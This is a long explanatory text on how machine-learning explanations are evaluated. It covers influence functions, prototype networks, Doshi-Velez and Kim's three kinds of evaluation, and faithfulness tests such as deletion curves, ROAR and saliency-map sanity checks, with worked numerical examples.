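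Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if developers removed a training example and retrained the model. Retraining once for every example would give the answer directly, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this typically infeasible. The usual formula, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) give it in *Under the Influence*, is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

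where z is the training example, z′ is the new case, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in the loss on z′ after removing z.

The formula works well on a simple model with one weight w and a loss of (w − z)²/2, where the best w is the average of the training numbers. Suppose there are 100 training numbers with an average of 3, one of them is 13, and the new case is 2. The gradients are 3 − 2 = 1 for the new case and 3 − 13 = −10 for the 13, and the curvature is 1, so removing the 13 should change the loss on the new case by about −10/100 = −0.1. Actually removing it lowers the average to about 2.90 and the loss from 0.500 to 0.404, a change of −0.096.

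Neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the formula requires training to have reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, and that the standard fixes change the quantity it estimates. A language model's Hessian is also far too large to invert, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one example can mislead. If a model learns the same fact from a thousand nearly identical sentences, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, but removing them all might prevent the model from learning the fact. Occlusion fails in the same way on the saturating function from the previous section.

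### How well do influence functions work on language models?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training sentences that taught a model something specific. They trained one model on all the data and another after removing every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the pattern or fact.

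| What the model had learned | Best share of the top ten sentences |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, such as "Which girls ran?" | 51% |
| Words that need a negation, such as "anymore" | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of a country | 35% |

For "himself" and "herself", a standard keyword search found relevant sentences every time. It did about as well as influence functions on word order in questions and worse on the rest. For facts learned from Wikipedia, one of the methods mostly returned sentences that mentioned only one of the fact's two names. For example, a sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France might rank highly when the question is what the capital of France is.

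A low share doesn't prove that the method selected the wrong examples. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", even though the first sentence lacks the pattern. Removing the sentences about a fact reduced accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the models had evidently learned many facts indirectly. The models were small and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text, and each result came from a single training run.

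Retraining is a more direct test. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a score that measures how well a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data. Retraining takes a lot of compute, about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted training data.

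Influence functions are useful for choosing which training examples to inspect, for instance when a developer is looking for wrong labels. They are weak evidence for deciding how much to pay a writer whose text helped train a model, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that using them this way could lead to unfair compensation. Influence scores also don't show which features of a sentence mattered.

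### Networks that classify by comparison

A prototype layer builds explanation by example into the network. In the design that Yu Zhang and colleagues describe, the network converts an input into a list of numbers and classifies the input by the list's distance from learned prototypes. During training, one extra penalty pushes every prototype to be close to at least one training example, and another pushes every training example to be close to at least one prototype, so that each example has a similar prototype to be compared with.

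ProtoPNet applies the idea to parts of an image. It compares each patch of a photograph with every prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. To score a class, it multiplies these similarities by that class's weights and adds the results. If a bird's head matches a sparrow prototype with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and its wing matches another with a similarity of 0.4 and a weight of 1, the score for "sparrow" is 2.2. The sum is easy to follow, but a reader who sees two matching patches can't tell whether the colour, the shape or the background made them similar. Wan and colleagues describe a successor, ProtoConcepts, that shows several patches for each prototype, which makes it easier to see what they have in common.

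Recent studies have examined whether the prototypes themselves make sense to people:

- In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist judged the prototypes of a ProtoPNet for medical images. About 88% of those for malignant cases were acceptable, but only 50% of those for benign ones.
- *Tell me why* (2025) took 50 images for each prototype in which it had contributed to the prediction. On average, 86% of them fitted a single category, such as a bird's breast.
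- *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) deals with prototypes that mix several concepts, the same problem that affects neurons. Users sort a prototype's patches into separate concepts, and the method splits the prototype accordingly.

These figures vary with the task and with who is judging, so an understandable architecture doesn't guarantee that people will understand a prototype network. They can still check its prototypes, however. For *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), researchers added irrelevant patches to bird photographs, trained a ProtoPNet on the photographs, and found that 27 of its 1,509 prototypes clearly showed a patch. An ordinary image classifier has no prototypes to check, though few users would have the patience to look through this many.

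Prototypes can also help people predict when an AI system will fail. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two groups of 25 people who watched an AI system drive in a car-racing game. One group saw prototypes and the other saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate failures but did not make them more confident overall.

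## How do Doshi-Velez and Kim separate the three kinds of evaluation?

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations into three kinds, depending on whether people take part and whether the task is the real one. The tests in the previous sections varied widely. Yang Zhang and colleagues checked attribution scores on hand-built networks for which they knew the correct scores. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to predict a model's behaviour from rules, and Wu and colleagues showed their decision trees to a sepsis specialist.

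In *Why Interpretability*, a 2016 workshop talk on joint work with Kim, Doshi-Velez argued that asking for "interpretability" is as vague as asking for "good predictions". Someone who wants good predictions has to say whether they mean, for example, high average accuracy or few missed cases, and that determines which test to use. Likewise, to choose a test for interpretability, we need to know why people want explanations.

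### Incompleteness

For Doshi-Velez and Kim, the reason is incompleteness: people can't fully specify what they want from a system. More data can reduce uncertainty, but not incompleteness. If a bank trained its model only to predict repayment but also wants it to be fair, extra records won't help, because nothing in the training refers to fairness. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which a problem is incomplete:

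- **Science:** researchers want knowledge, but nobody can fully specify what counts as knowledge. They ask for explanations that they can turn into it.
- **Safety:** engineers can't test a complex system on every input or list every output that would be unacceptable.
- **Ethics:** even if people can encode some protections against discrimination, they may not have thought of every bias. Nobody set out to put gender bias into word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), but researchers found it there afterwards.
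- **Mismatched objectives:** a clinical system might choose the treatment that best controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to it.
- **Trade-offs:** privacy and accuracy may both be well defined, but people may have to decide case by case how much of one to give up for the other.

Besides letter sorting and collision avoidance, Doshi-Velez and Kim count ad servers among the systems that don't need explanations. That is debatable, since a system that chooses who sees a job advertisement could discriminate. In their tutorial, they add that an explanation can be unwelcome if it helps people game the system. For instance, a spammer who knew the spam filter's points rule could keep every message below 2 points.

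Explanations are also a fallback for when researchers cannot formally define what they want from a system. Once they have a formal definition of privacy, for example, they can test a system against it directly and may not need an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want to judge explanations by whether they help someone with the part of the problem that nobody could formalise.

### Who takes part, and in what task?

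| Kind of test | Human subjects? | Task | Cost | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Yes, the intended users | The real one, or a close part of it | High | The explanation helps these users with this task |
| Human-grounded | Yes, often lay people | A simplified one | Medium | People can understand and use this kind of explanation |
| Functionally-grounded | No | A formal proxy | Low | The explanation does well on the proxy |

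The two questions allow a fourth combination, the real task without people, which Doshi-Velez and Kim don't discuss. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) describe something close to it, which they call simulation evaluation. For example, experimenters could train some image models to rely on the presence of a person when detecting a tennis racket. They could then calculate how strongly each explanation points to the person, without asking anyone to look at the explanations.

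**Application-grounded tests** measure whether an explanation helps people do their actual work. If a method is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, the experimenters have doctors use it to diagnose patients. They might count how many diagnoses are correct, or how many of the model's errors the doctors catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim borrow this standard from research on human-computer interaction, where a system that gives homework hints has to improve students' results on a later test. Experts can also do a shorter or partial version of the task, which makes them easier to recruit.

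Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations written by people an important baseline. Suppose doctors reach the right diagnosis in 70% of cases with a model's prediction alone, 76% when software adds an explanation, and 85% when a colleague explains the case. The software's explanation helps, but less than half as much as the colleague's. Without the human baseline, we would see the improvement but not how much more a good explanation could help.

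These tests give strong evidence about one application, but they take a lot of time and money. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that the tests also make it hard to compare one piece of work with another. If one team's method helps radiologists and another's helps loan officers, the results don't show which method is better.

**Human-grounded tests** use a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay people can take part, so experimenters can recruit more participants for less money. These tests are best for general questions, such as which explanations people understand when they have little time, because the experimenters can control how difficult the task is. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three designs:

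- **Binary forced choice:** participants see two explanations and choose the better one.
- **Forward simulation:** participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** participants see an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change to produce a desired output. In a common variant, they say how a given change would affect the output.

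Forced choice measures only plausibility, since people may prefer an explanation that is wrong about the model. The simulation tests compare people's answers with the model's behaviour, whether or not the model is right. If the spam filter lets an obviously fraudulent email through, a participant who predicted "inbox" is correct.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also count an older test of topic models as a form of forward simulation. A topic model groups words that tend to occur together, and the experimenters add an unrelated word to one of the groups. If people can pick out "violin" from "goal, referee, violin, league, striker", they have probably understood what the group is about.

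*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a flaw in forward simulation. If participants can see the explanation while they predict the model's output, an explanation that reveals the output gets a perfect score even if it contains nothing else useful. Colin and colleagues therefore show participants explanations only during a learning phase, then test them on new inputs without explanations.

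**Functionally-grounded tests** replace people with a formal proxy, such as the number of features in a model. They are cheap and need no ethics approval. Making a model do well on a chosen proxy is an ordinary, though often difficult, optimisation problem. Choosing the proxy is harder. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask, for example, whether a model with 5 units would save more patients than one with 10.

For this reason, Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functional tests most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy. If experiments have shown that people can use short decision trees, a researcher can report a more accurate tree of the same length without repeating the experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow functional tests when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. The exception for immature methods is easy to overuse, because most methods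 are new when their inventors publish them. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, cite a survey in which only about 20% of work proposing automatic measures included checks on real users.

### One explanation, tested three ways

The function f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) shows how the tests can give conflicting results for a single explanation. At (1, 1) its output is 1, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input a score of 0.5. Suppose a person reads these scores in the most natural way, as amounts that add up to the output.

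This explanation would pass a functionally-grounded test of completeness, since its scores add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the change in output from the reference (0, 0). It could fail another functionally-grounded test that removes x₁ and compares the fall in output with x₁'s score, because the output does not fall but the score is 0.5.

The human-grounded tests would also give conflicting results. In a forced choice between (0.5, 0.5) and the plain gradient's (0, 0), most people would probably pick (0.5, 0.5), because it seems odd that neither input mattered. In forward simulation, the reader adds the scores and correctly predicts an output of 1, which is the loophole that Colin and colleagues describe. In the counterfactual test, the reader has to predict the output without x₁. The reader subtracts 0.5 and answers 0.5, but the model still outputs 1.

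The gradient's scores of (0, 0) would lead a reader to the right answer here, but to the wrong one if the experimenter removed both inputs, because the output would then fall to 0. The result of a counterfactual test therefore depends on which changes the experimenter asks about. It also depends on what the reader knows, since someone who knew how Shapley values work would not expect the output to fall by 0.5.

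The result of an application-grounded test would depend on the application. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are signals from two smoke detectors, and a fire alarm sounds only if the output is 1. An engineer wants to know if one detector can safely be switched off for repairs. Given scores of 0.5 each, the engineer would conclude that the alarm needs both detectors and might put off the repair. A colleague's explanation, "either one is enough", would lead to the right decision, so the scores would do badly against this human baseline. Suppose instead that two departments each asked for a machine they can share, and either request would have been enough for the company to buy it. For an accountant dividing the bill, 0.5 each is a sensible answer.

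### The matrix of tasks and methods

Testing every explanation in every application would be far too expensive, so Doshi-Velez and Kim want cheaper tests that indicate how explanations would perform in real applications. That requires knowing which proxies suit which applications, and what a simplified task has to keep. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), including Doshi-Velez, still call the design of simplified tasks an open question. They suggest that if people use explanations to decide when to rely on a model, a test should measure whether participants can tell that the model is unsure, but forward simulation doesn't measure this.

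Doshi-Velez and Kim propose collecting data in a large table. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each entry records how well people did the task with that method. One entry might record how well a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

A technique called matrix factorisation, which streaming services use to recommend films, could then look for patterns. It gives every task and every method a few numbers, chosen so that multiplying them together approximately reproduces the table:

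performance ≈ t₁m₁ + t₂m₂

Here t₁ and t₂ describe the task, m₁ and m₂ describe the method, and the predicted performance is t₁m₁ + t₂m₂. Suppose (t₁, t₂) is (0.9, 0.1) for a decision at a patient's bedside and (0.1, 0.9) for a scientist exploring a dataset. If short rules have (m₁, m₂) = (0.8, 0.2), their predicted performance is 0.74 at the bedside and 0.26 for the scientist. If a full decision tree has (0.3, 0.7), its predicted performance is 0.34 at the bedside and 0.66 for the scientist.

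Researchers can use these numbers to predict a method's score on a new task without testing the method on it. If experimenters find that short rules and the full tree both score 0.5 on the new task, the task's numbers must be (0.5, 0.5). If earlier tasks gave prototypes the numbers (0.6, 0.6), their predicted score on the new task is 0.6.

The factorisation doesn't show what the numbers mean, and many sets of numbers reproduce the table equally well. For example, we could double t₁ for every task and halve m₁ for every method. Researchers would have to guess what the tasks with similar numbers have in common. They could then test the guess with cheaper human-grounded experiments.

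Doshi-Velez and Kim offer some guesses of their own. Tasks might need similar explanations if they are alike in these respects:

- **Global or local:** whether the person needs to understand a general pattern or one decision.
- **Area and severity of incompleteness:** which part of the problem people failed to specify, and how badly. Someone who is curious about self-driving cars has a vaguer question than an engineer who wants to know which sensor readings would make the car leave the road by 10 cm.
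- **Time:** a doctor at the bedside has moments, while a scientist may have days.
- **Expertise:** what the person already knows, and how complex an explanation they expect. A specialist may prefer a larger model that confirms familiar facts.

On this view, preventing medical errors at the bedside may resemble spotting abusive posts on social media, because both involve a quick decision about one case.

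The guesses about methods concern cognitive chunks, the basic units of an explanation. Kim and Doshi-Velez illustrate them with conference names. A machine learning researcher can remember "ICML, UAI, NIPS" as three chunks, but "LMCI, AIU, PSNI" is eleven separate letters. Methods might differ in:

- **Form:** whether the chunks are raw features, meaningful concepts such as "neurological disorder", or prototypes.
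- **Number:** how many chunks there are. A prototype holds more information than a feature, so people may not be able to handle as many.
- **Compositionality:** whether the explanation builds larger units out of smaller ones, so that people have less to process at once.
- **Interactions:** whether the chunks combine in simple ways, for instance so that more of one always raises the output.
- **Uncertainty:** whether the explanation involves probabilities or randomness, and how well people understand them.

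These lists are provisional. For instance, the paper treats the user's expertise as a property of the task, while the tutorial lists "audience training" among the properties of methods.

### Matching the claim to the test

Until researchers know how the levels are related, Doshi-Velez and Kim advise them to make claims that match their tests. A functional test is enough for a paper that contributes a better way to optimise some definition of interpretability. A claim that a method helps with an application needs a test in that application, or at least an experiment with people on a closely related task. Wu and colleagues, for instance, showed that tree regularisation gave more accurate networks for trees of a given length. That result supports a claim about optimisation, but showing that doctors make better decisions with these networks would require an experiment with doctors.

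Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask authors to state how their problem is incomplete, which kind of test they used, and which task and method factors are relevant. This would make papers easier to compare, even those that don't contribute to a shared matrix.

The rule is somewhat lenient because researchers can support claims about applications with results from a simplified task. This is reasonable only if performance on the simplified task predicts performance on the real one, which researchers have to establish by experiment.

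### How far have attempts to build the matrix got?

Doshi-Velez and Kim described a matrix based on experts doing real work, but researchers have built only small tables that fall short of this. Colin and colleagues came closest in form, with six attribution methods and three image tasks. In the husky task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, and explanations could reveal this. In the leaf task, the model had learned a way to classify leaves that non-experts would struggle to work out. The third task used photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and the model had misclassified half of them.

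The 1,150 participants, who were online workers, studied examples and then predicted the model's outputs on new images. The table shows their accuracy with explanations divided by the accuracy of people who had none, averaged over three sessions. A value above 1 means the explanations helped.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency map) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
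| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the best method for the husky task and the worst for ImageNet, where no method helped. The tests are human-grounded because predicting a model's output is a simplified task, although Colin and colleagues call the tasks real-world scenarios. The simplification also made the tests affordable, at about $50 per method and task, or roughly $900 for the table. Three tasks provide too little data for a factorisation to produce reliable results.

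Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, also found that the best method depended on the task. They gave each online worker one of several kinds of explanation, with 20 workers for each kind. Asked whether raising a feature would raise the model's output, workers with LIME were right 69% of the time and workers with SHAP 41%, no better than the 49% for workers with no explanation. The workers with SHAP were making the mistake in the (0.5, 0.5) example. But when the task was to detect whether the training data contained a certain error, SHAP did better than LIME, by 67% to 48%.

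Chen and colleagues' main idea was to fill in such a table by simulation and test only the promising entries with people. They trained a machine learning model to do the participant's task with the same information. The same methods worked best for the simulated participants as for people, but the simulated participants were much more accurate, reaching over 99% with LIME on the counterfactual question. A simulation can therefore show that an explanation contains the information needed for the task, but not how many people will manage to use it.

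Nofshin and colleagues, who include Doshi-Velez, replaced the columns of methods with properties of explanations. A study that finds LIME better than Anchors doesn't show why, so its result is hard to apply to a new task. They constructed attributions that were as faithful as possible, in some cases with the added requirement that they be sparse (few non-zero scores), robust (similar for similar inputs) or both. Simulated users, in the form of tiny decision trees, then predicted which would work best for three tasks:

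- For detecting whether a model used a forbidden feature, faithful attributions with no added requirement, because small but real effects matter.
- For counterfactual questions, robust attributions, because they capture the general trend and not local wiggles.
- For forward simulation, faithful or sparse attributions, with sparse ones better for people who can process only a little information.

Nofshin and colleagues tested these predictions on 156 people, who used the explanations to diagnose imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Of 17 predicted differences between types of explanation, 7 held for all participants and 13 for the better-performing half of each group. None went in the opposite direction. The count of 13 is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving out the lower half removes much of the variation that could hide a lack of effect. They had also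 deliberately included test questions on which the simulated users had shown the predicted difference, and most groups had only about ten people.

Liao and colleagues covered more tasks by asking for opinions instead of measuring performance. They asked 35 experts and 32 potential users to rate, from 1 to 5, how important 12 properties were for up to six uses of explanations. Covering everything the model takes into account scored 4.28 for auditing a model but only 3.34 for supporting a decision. Compactness, which is close to sparsity, ranked near the bottom overall.

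The experts' ratings varied significantly with what the explanation was for, but not with whether the system dealt with investments, loans, hiring, medicine or criminal justice. This fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's guess that very different applications can have similar needs. But the survey had only about seven experts per application, so it could easily have missed a difference between applications. People may also be wrong about which explanations would help them.

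Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, propose starting from the factors without filling in the matrix. A designer would ask users what kind of explanation they need, then build a method that provides it or show that no method can. A chemist, for example, might ask for the parts of a molecule that led a network to classify it as toxic. This avoids the work of filling in the matrix, but the designer has to start again with each new group of users and still needs to test whether the explanation those users asked for helps them.

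## What do functionally-grounded tests measure?

Functionally-grounded tests score an explanation without involving people, but the term now has two meanings. Doshi-Velez and Kim use it for tests that score a proxy for human understanding, such as how few features a model uses.

Other authors use the term for tests of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) keeps the three categories but describes functionally-grounded evaluation in this way. It also applies the labels to explanations themselves, calling an explanation "human-grounded" if people find it useful and "functionally-grounded" if it is faithful. The two meanings of "functionally-grounded evaluation" are easy to confuse because most tests of faithfulness don't need people either. But a good score could mean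 that an explanation is short or that it is accurate, and these properties often conflict.

Suppose the spam filter processes 100 messages and marks as spam 2 of the 60 from known senders and 30 of the 40 from strangers. The explanation "it marks strangers' messages as spam" has one condition and matches 88 of the 100 decisions. The points rule matches all 100 but takes longer to apply. A printout of the eleven weights and biases reproduces even the exact scores, but few office workers could use it.

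*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) notes that it is trivial to produce an explanation that is easy to understand but unconnected to the prediction. Madsen and colleagues consider some loss of faithfulness unavoidable, because people want an explanation to pick one or two causes out of many.

### Size, overlap and concentration

For rules and trees, the usual measures are the number of rules, the number of conditions in each rule and the depth of the tree. The 2021 survey of neural network interpretability points out that these mainly show how efficiently a person can read the explanation. These measures are of little use alone, because the smallest explanation of the spam filter, "it never marks anything as spam", has no conditions and still matches 68 of the 100 decisions. Researchers therefore need to report size together with agreement.

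The main measure for hidden neurons is Network Dissection's overlap score. The 2021 survey found no good measure for the pictures that activation maximisation produces.

Attribution can be tested with entropy, a measure similar to size that is low when a saliency map concentrates on a few regions. Such a map is easier to read, but it is wrong if the network used the whole image. Most other tests of attribution measure faithfulness.

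### Deletion curves

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures the effect on the output:

1. Rank the features of an input by their scores.
2. Remove the highest-ranked features, for example by covering pixels with noise.
3. Run the model again and record how far the probability of its original prediction falls.
4. Remove the next features, and continue until there are enough points to draw a curve.
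5. Average the curves over many inputs.

An explanation does better if the score falls steeply when the first features are removed. For example, the spam filter gives a score of 0.85 to a stranger's message with three links and one exclamation mark. If an explanation ranks the links first, removing them lowers the score to 0.46, and removing the exclamation mark as well lowers it to 0.39. If it ranks the exclamation mark first, removing that lowers the score only to 0.81, and removing the links as well lowers it to 0.39, so the first ranking is better.

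Greying out parts of a photograph makes it unlike the images the network was trained on, whereas a message with its links removed still looks ordinary. A network may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, so the predicted probability might fall because the picture is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered.

Yang Zhang and colleagues measured this problem with their hand-built networks, for which they knew how well each attribution method had done. One version of the network gave erratic outputs when given an unfamiliar colour, as a trained network might. On this version, the deletion test's ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.47 with the true ranking, compared with 0.61 on a version without this behaviour. For the insertion test, which adds the highest-ranked pixels first instead of removing them, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.42. Erratic responses to unfamiliar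 inputs therefore made both tests less accurate, but neither was very accurate even without them.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve the problem by retraining the network on altered images, so that they would no longer be unfamiliar. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

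1. Train a network and compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered training set, five times over, and measure their accuracy on the matching test set.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after replacing random pixels. A good attribution method should lower accuracy more.

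They tested 18 methods and variants on three image collections. Their results for random pixels show why retraining matters. On ImageNet, the original network was 76.68% accurate. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but retrained networks still reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network, not because they had lost information.

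Replacing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than replacing random pixels, at every level and on all three collections. SmoothGrad did no better. Only two kinds of method clearly beat random choice: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

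ROAR's drawback is that it tests a retrained network instead of the one the scores explain. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak, although the wings would work equally well. A faithful explanation highlights the beak. When the beak is removed from the images, the retrained network learns to use the wings, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation looks bad.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features but reply that accuracy should drop sharply once all of them are gone, which is why they remove pixels at several levels. They also tried ROAR on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16. For the worst possible ranking, accuracy with retraining correctly stayed level until 75% of the features were gone, whereas without retraining it fell quickly. This result supports retraining, but it doesn't solve the problem in the bird example, because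 a faithful explanation need not rank the wings highly.

Later work found that ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), one method scored slightly worse than two others that produce smoother maps, and smoothing its maps eliminated the difference.

Song, Cha and Seo tested this more systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop). They blurred finished attribution maps without using the network, the image or the label, so the blurring could not add information about the network. The blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score on ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently to reduce other biases, in 78 of 81.

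A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can fill in scattered gaps more easily than one large gap. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% accurate when a random rectangle covering half the image was removed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so the two methods may have succeeded because they found the right objects or because they removed pixels in large blocks. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the ROAR scores.

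### Randomising the weights or the labels

Another kind of test checks whether an explanation depends on the trained network at all. An edge detector is a filter that outlines the objects in any image, without using a network or training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that its output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail. The first randomises the weights:

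1. Compute the saliency map for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer back to the first, until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Compare each map with the original, for example by correlating the order in which they rank the pixels.

The second randomises the labels:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images.
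2. Train a network on them until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels.
3. Compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

In both tests, a method fails if its maps hardly change. If assigning the diagnoses at random did not change a map of a CT scan, the map could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomisation test. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Both multiply by the pixel values, so the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised. But the signs of the scores changed, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once, which a person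 looking at the maps could easily miss.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the choice of images may explain why a method fails the test. If a photograph contains only one object, a map that highlights the object may be correct for the trained network and also be what an untrained network produces. They therefore made images by placing two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups, here the espresso. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

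This shows that the map from guided backpropagation sometimes depends on what the network has learned. But many real photographs contain one central object, and for these a user still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

Passing the tests is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Any score computed from the weights is likely to change when the weights do, even if the formula is meaningless. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights greatly changed its maps, and concludes that the maps show what the model sees. The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

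### Should similar inputs get similar scores?

Some researchers also want attribution to be continuous, meaning that similar inputs should get similar scores. To test this, they change an input slightly, check that the prediction is the same, recompute the scores and measure how much they changed.

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object to the continuity test because a network's reasoning may change even when its prediction stays the same. They built a film review classifier in which one part selects about 20% of the words and a second part classifies the review from those words alone. For 31.8% of the reviews, they could replace 10% of the words with others of similar meaning so that the prediction stayed the same but the classifier selected a completely different set of words. A faithful explanation would have to change just as much, and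 would therefore fail the test.

They suggest applying the test only to networks that resist such changes, or only to confident predictions. Unstable explanations can still be a practical problem, but the instability may come from the network.

### Agreement with human annotations

Researchers often test attribution methods by comparing their scores with evidence marked by people, such as the words in a review that annotators consider positive. This measures plausibility, meaning agreement with human judgment, but not whether the scores identify what the network used, because a network may use different evidence from a person.

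Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that reads a passage and answers multiple-choice questions about it. The model was 65.7% accurate. When they deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and the four possible answers, the model still chose the same answer 64.0% of the time. Most annotators would mark the question as essential, but for many of these predictions a faithful explanation would give the question little weight.

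They accept that agreement with annotators is some evidence that an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Methods such as gradients don't use the annotations, so any similarity might come from that reasoning. But the edge detector can also produce a plausible picture from the image alone. Disagreement is even harder to interpret, because either the explanation or the model's reasoning could be wrong.

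### Why faithfulness metrics disagree

Ju and colleagues also showed that the choice of metric can determine which method scores best. They compared three ways to score the words in film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word and measures the effect. Marg replaces the word with likely alternatives and averages the results. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing the rest of the sentence with blank padding. The table gives the results of three tests, and higher is better in each.

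| Method | Delete the important words | Replace the important words with likely ones | Pad the unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scored best on the test that most resembled it. A deletion test that removes a single word performs the same calculation as leave-one-out, so it partly measures how similar another method is to leave-one-out. A developer could therefore choose a metric that favours their own method, even without meaning to.

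Each of these metrics does measure something definite. Deleting words tests what the model does when words are missing, while replacing them tests how it treats other natural sentences. This justifies choosing a metric for a stated purpose, but not ranking methods by faithfulness in general. Madsen and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure faithfulness. More recently, researchers have started to test the metrics themselves, and Song and colleagues cite a 2025 framework for estimating how inconsistent the metrics are.

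### Tests with a known answer

These problems arise because nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary network. One remedy is to design a task for which the correct explanation is known, such as the one with pictures of an espresso and a baboon. A network can reach high accuracy on that task only by attending to the right object.

A network may not use every feature that its training data was designed to make important. Yang Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter, but it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A benchmark based on the design of the data would have penalised a faithful explanation for leaving out the centre. They therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand. One of these networks has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, which makes it about the size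 of a small trained network.

Passing a test on such a network is still only weak evidence that a method works on trained networks. Researchers can make the test more realistic by training the network, but then they are less certain of the correct answer.

### What would a correct explanation be?

Even a test with a known answer requires someone to decide what counts as correct. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually skip this step. They say researchers tend to invent an algorithm first and then look for uses, so an important feature is defined as whatever the algorithm picks out.

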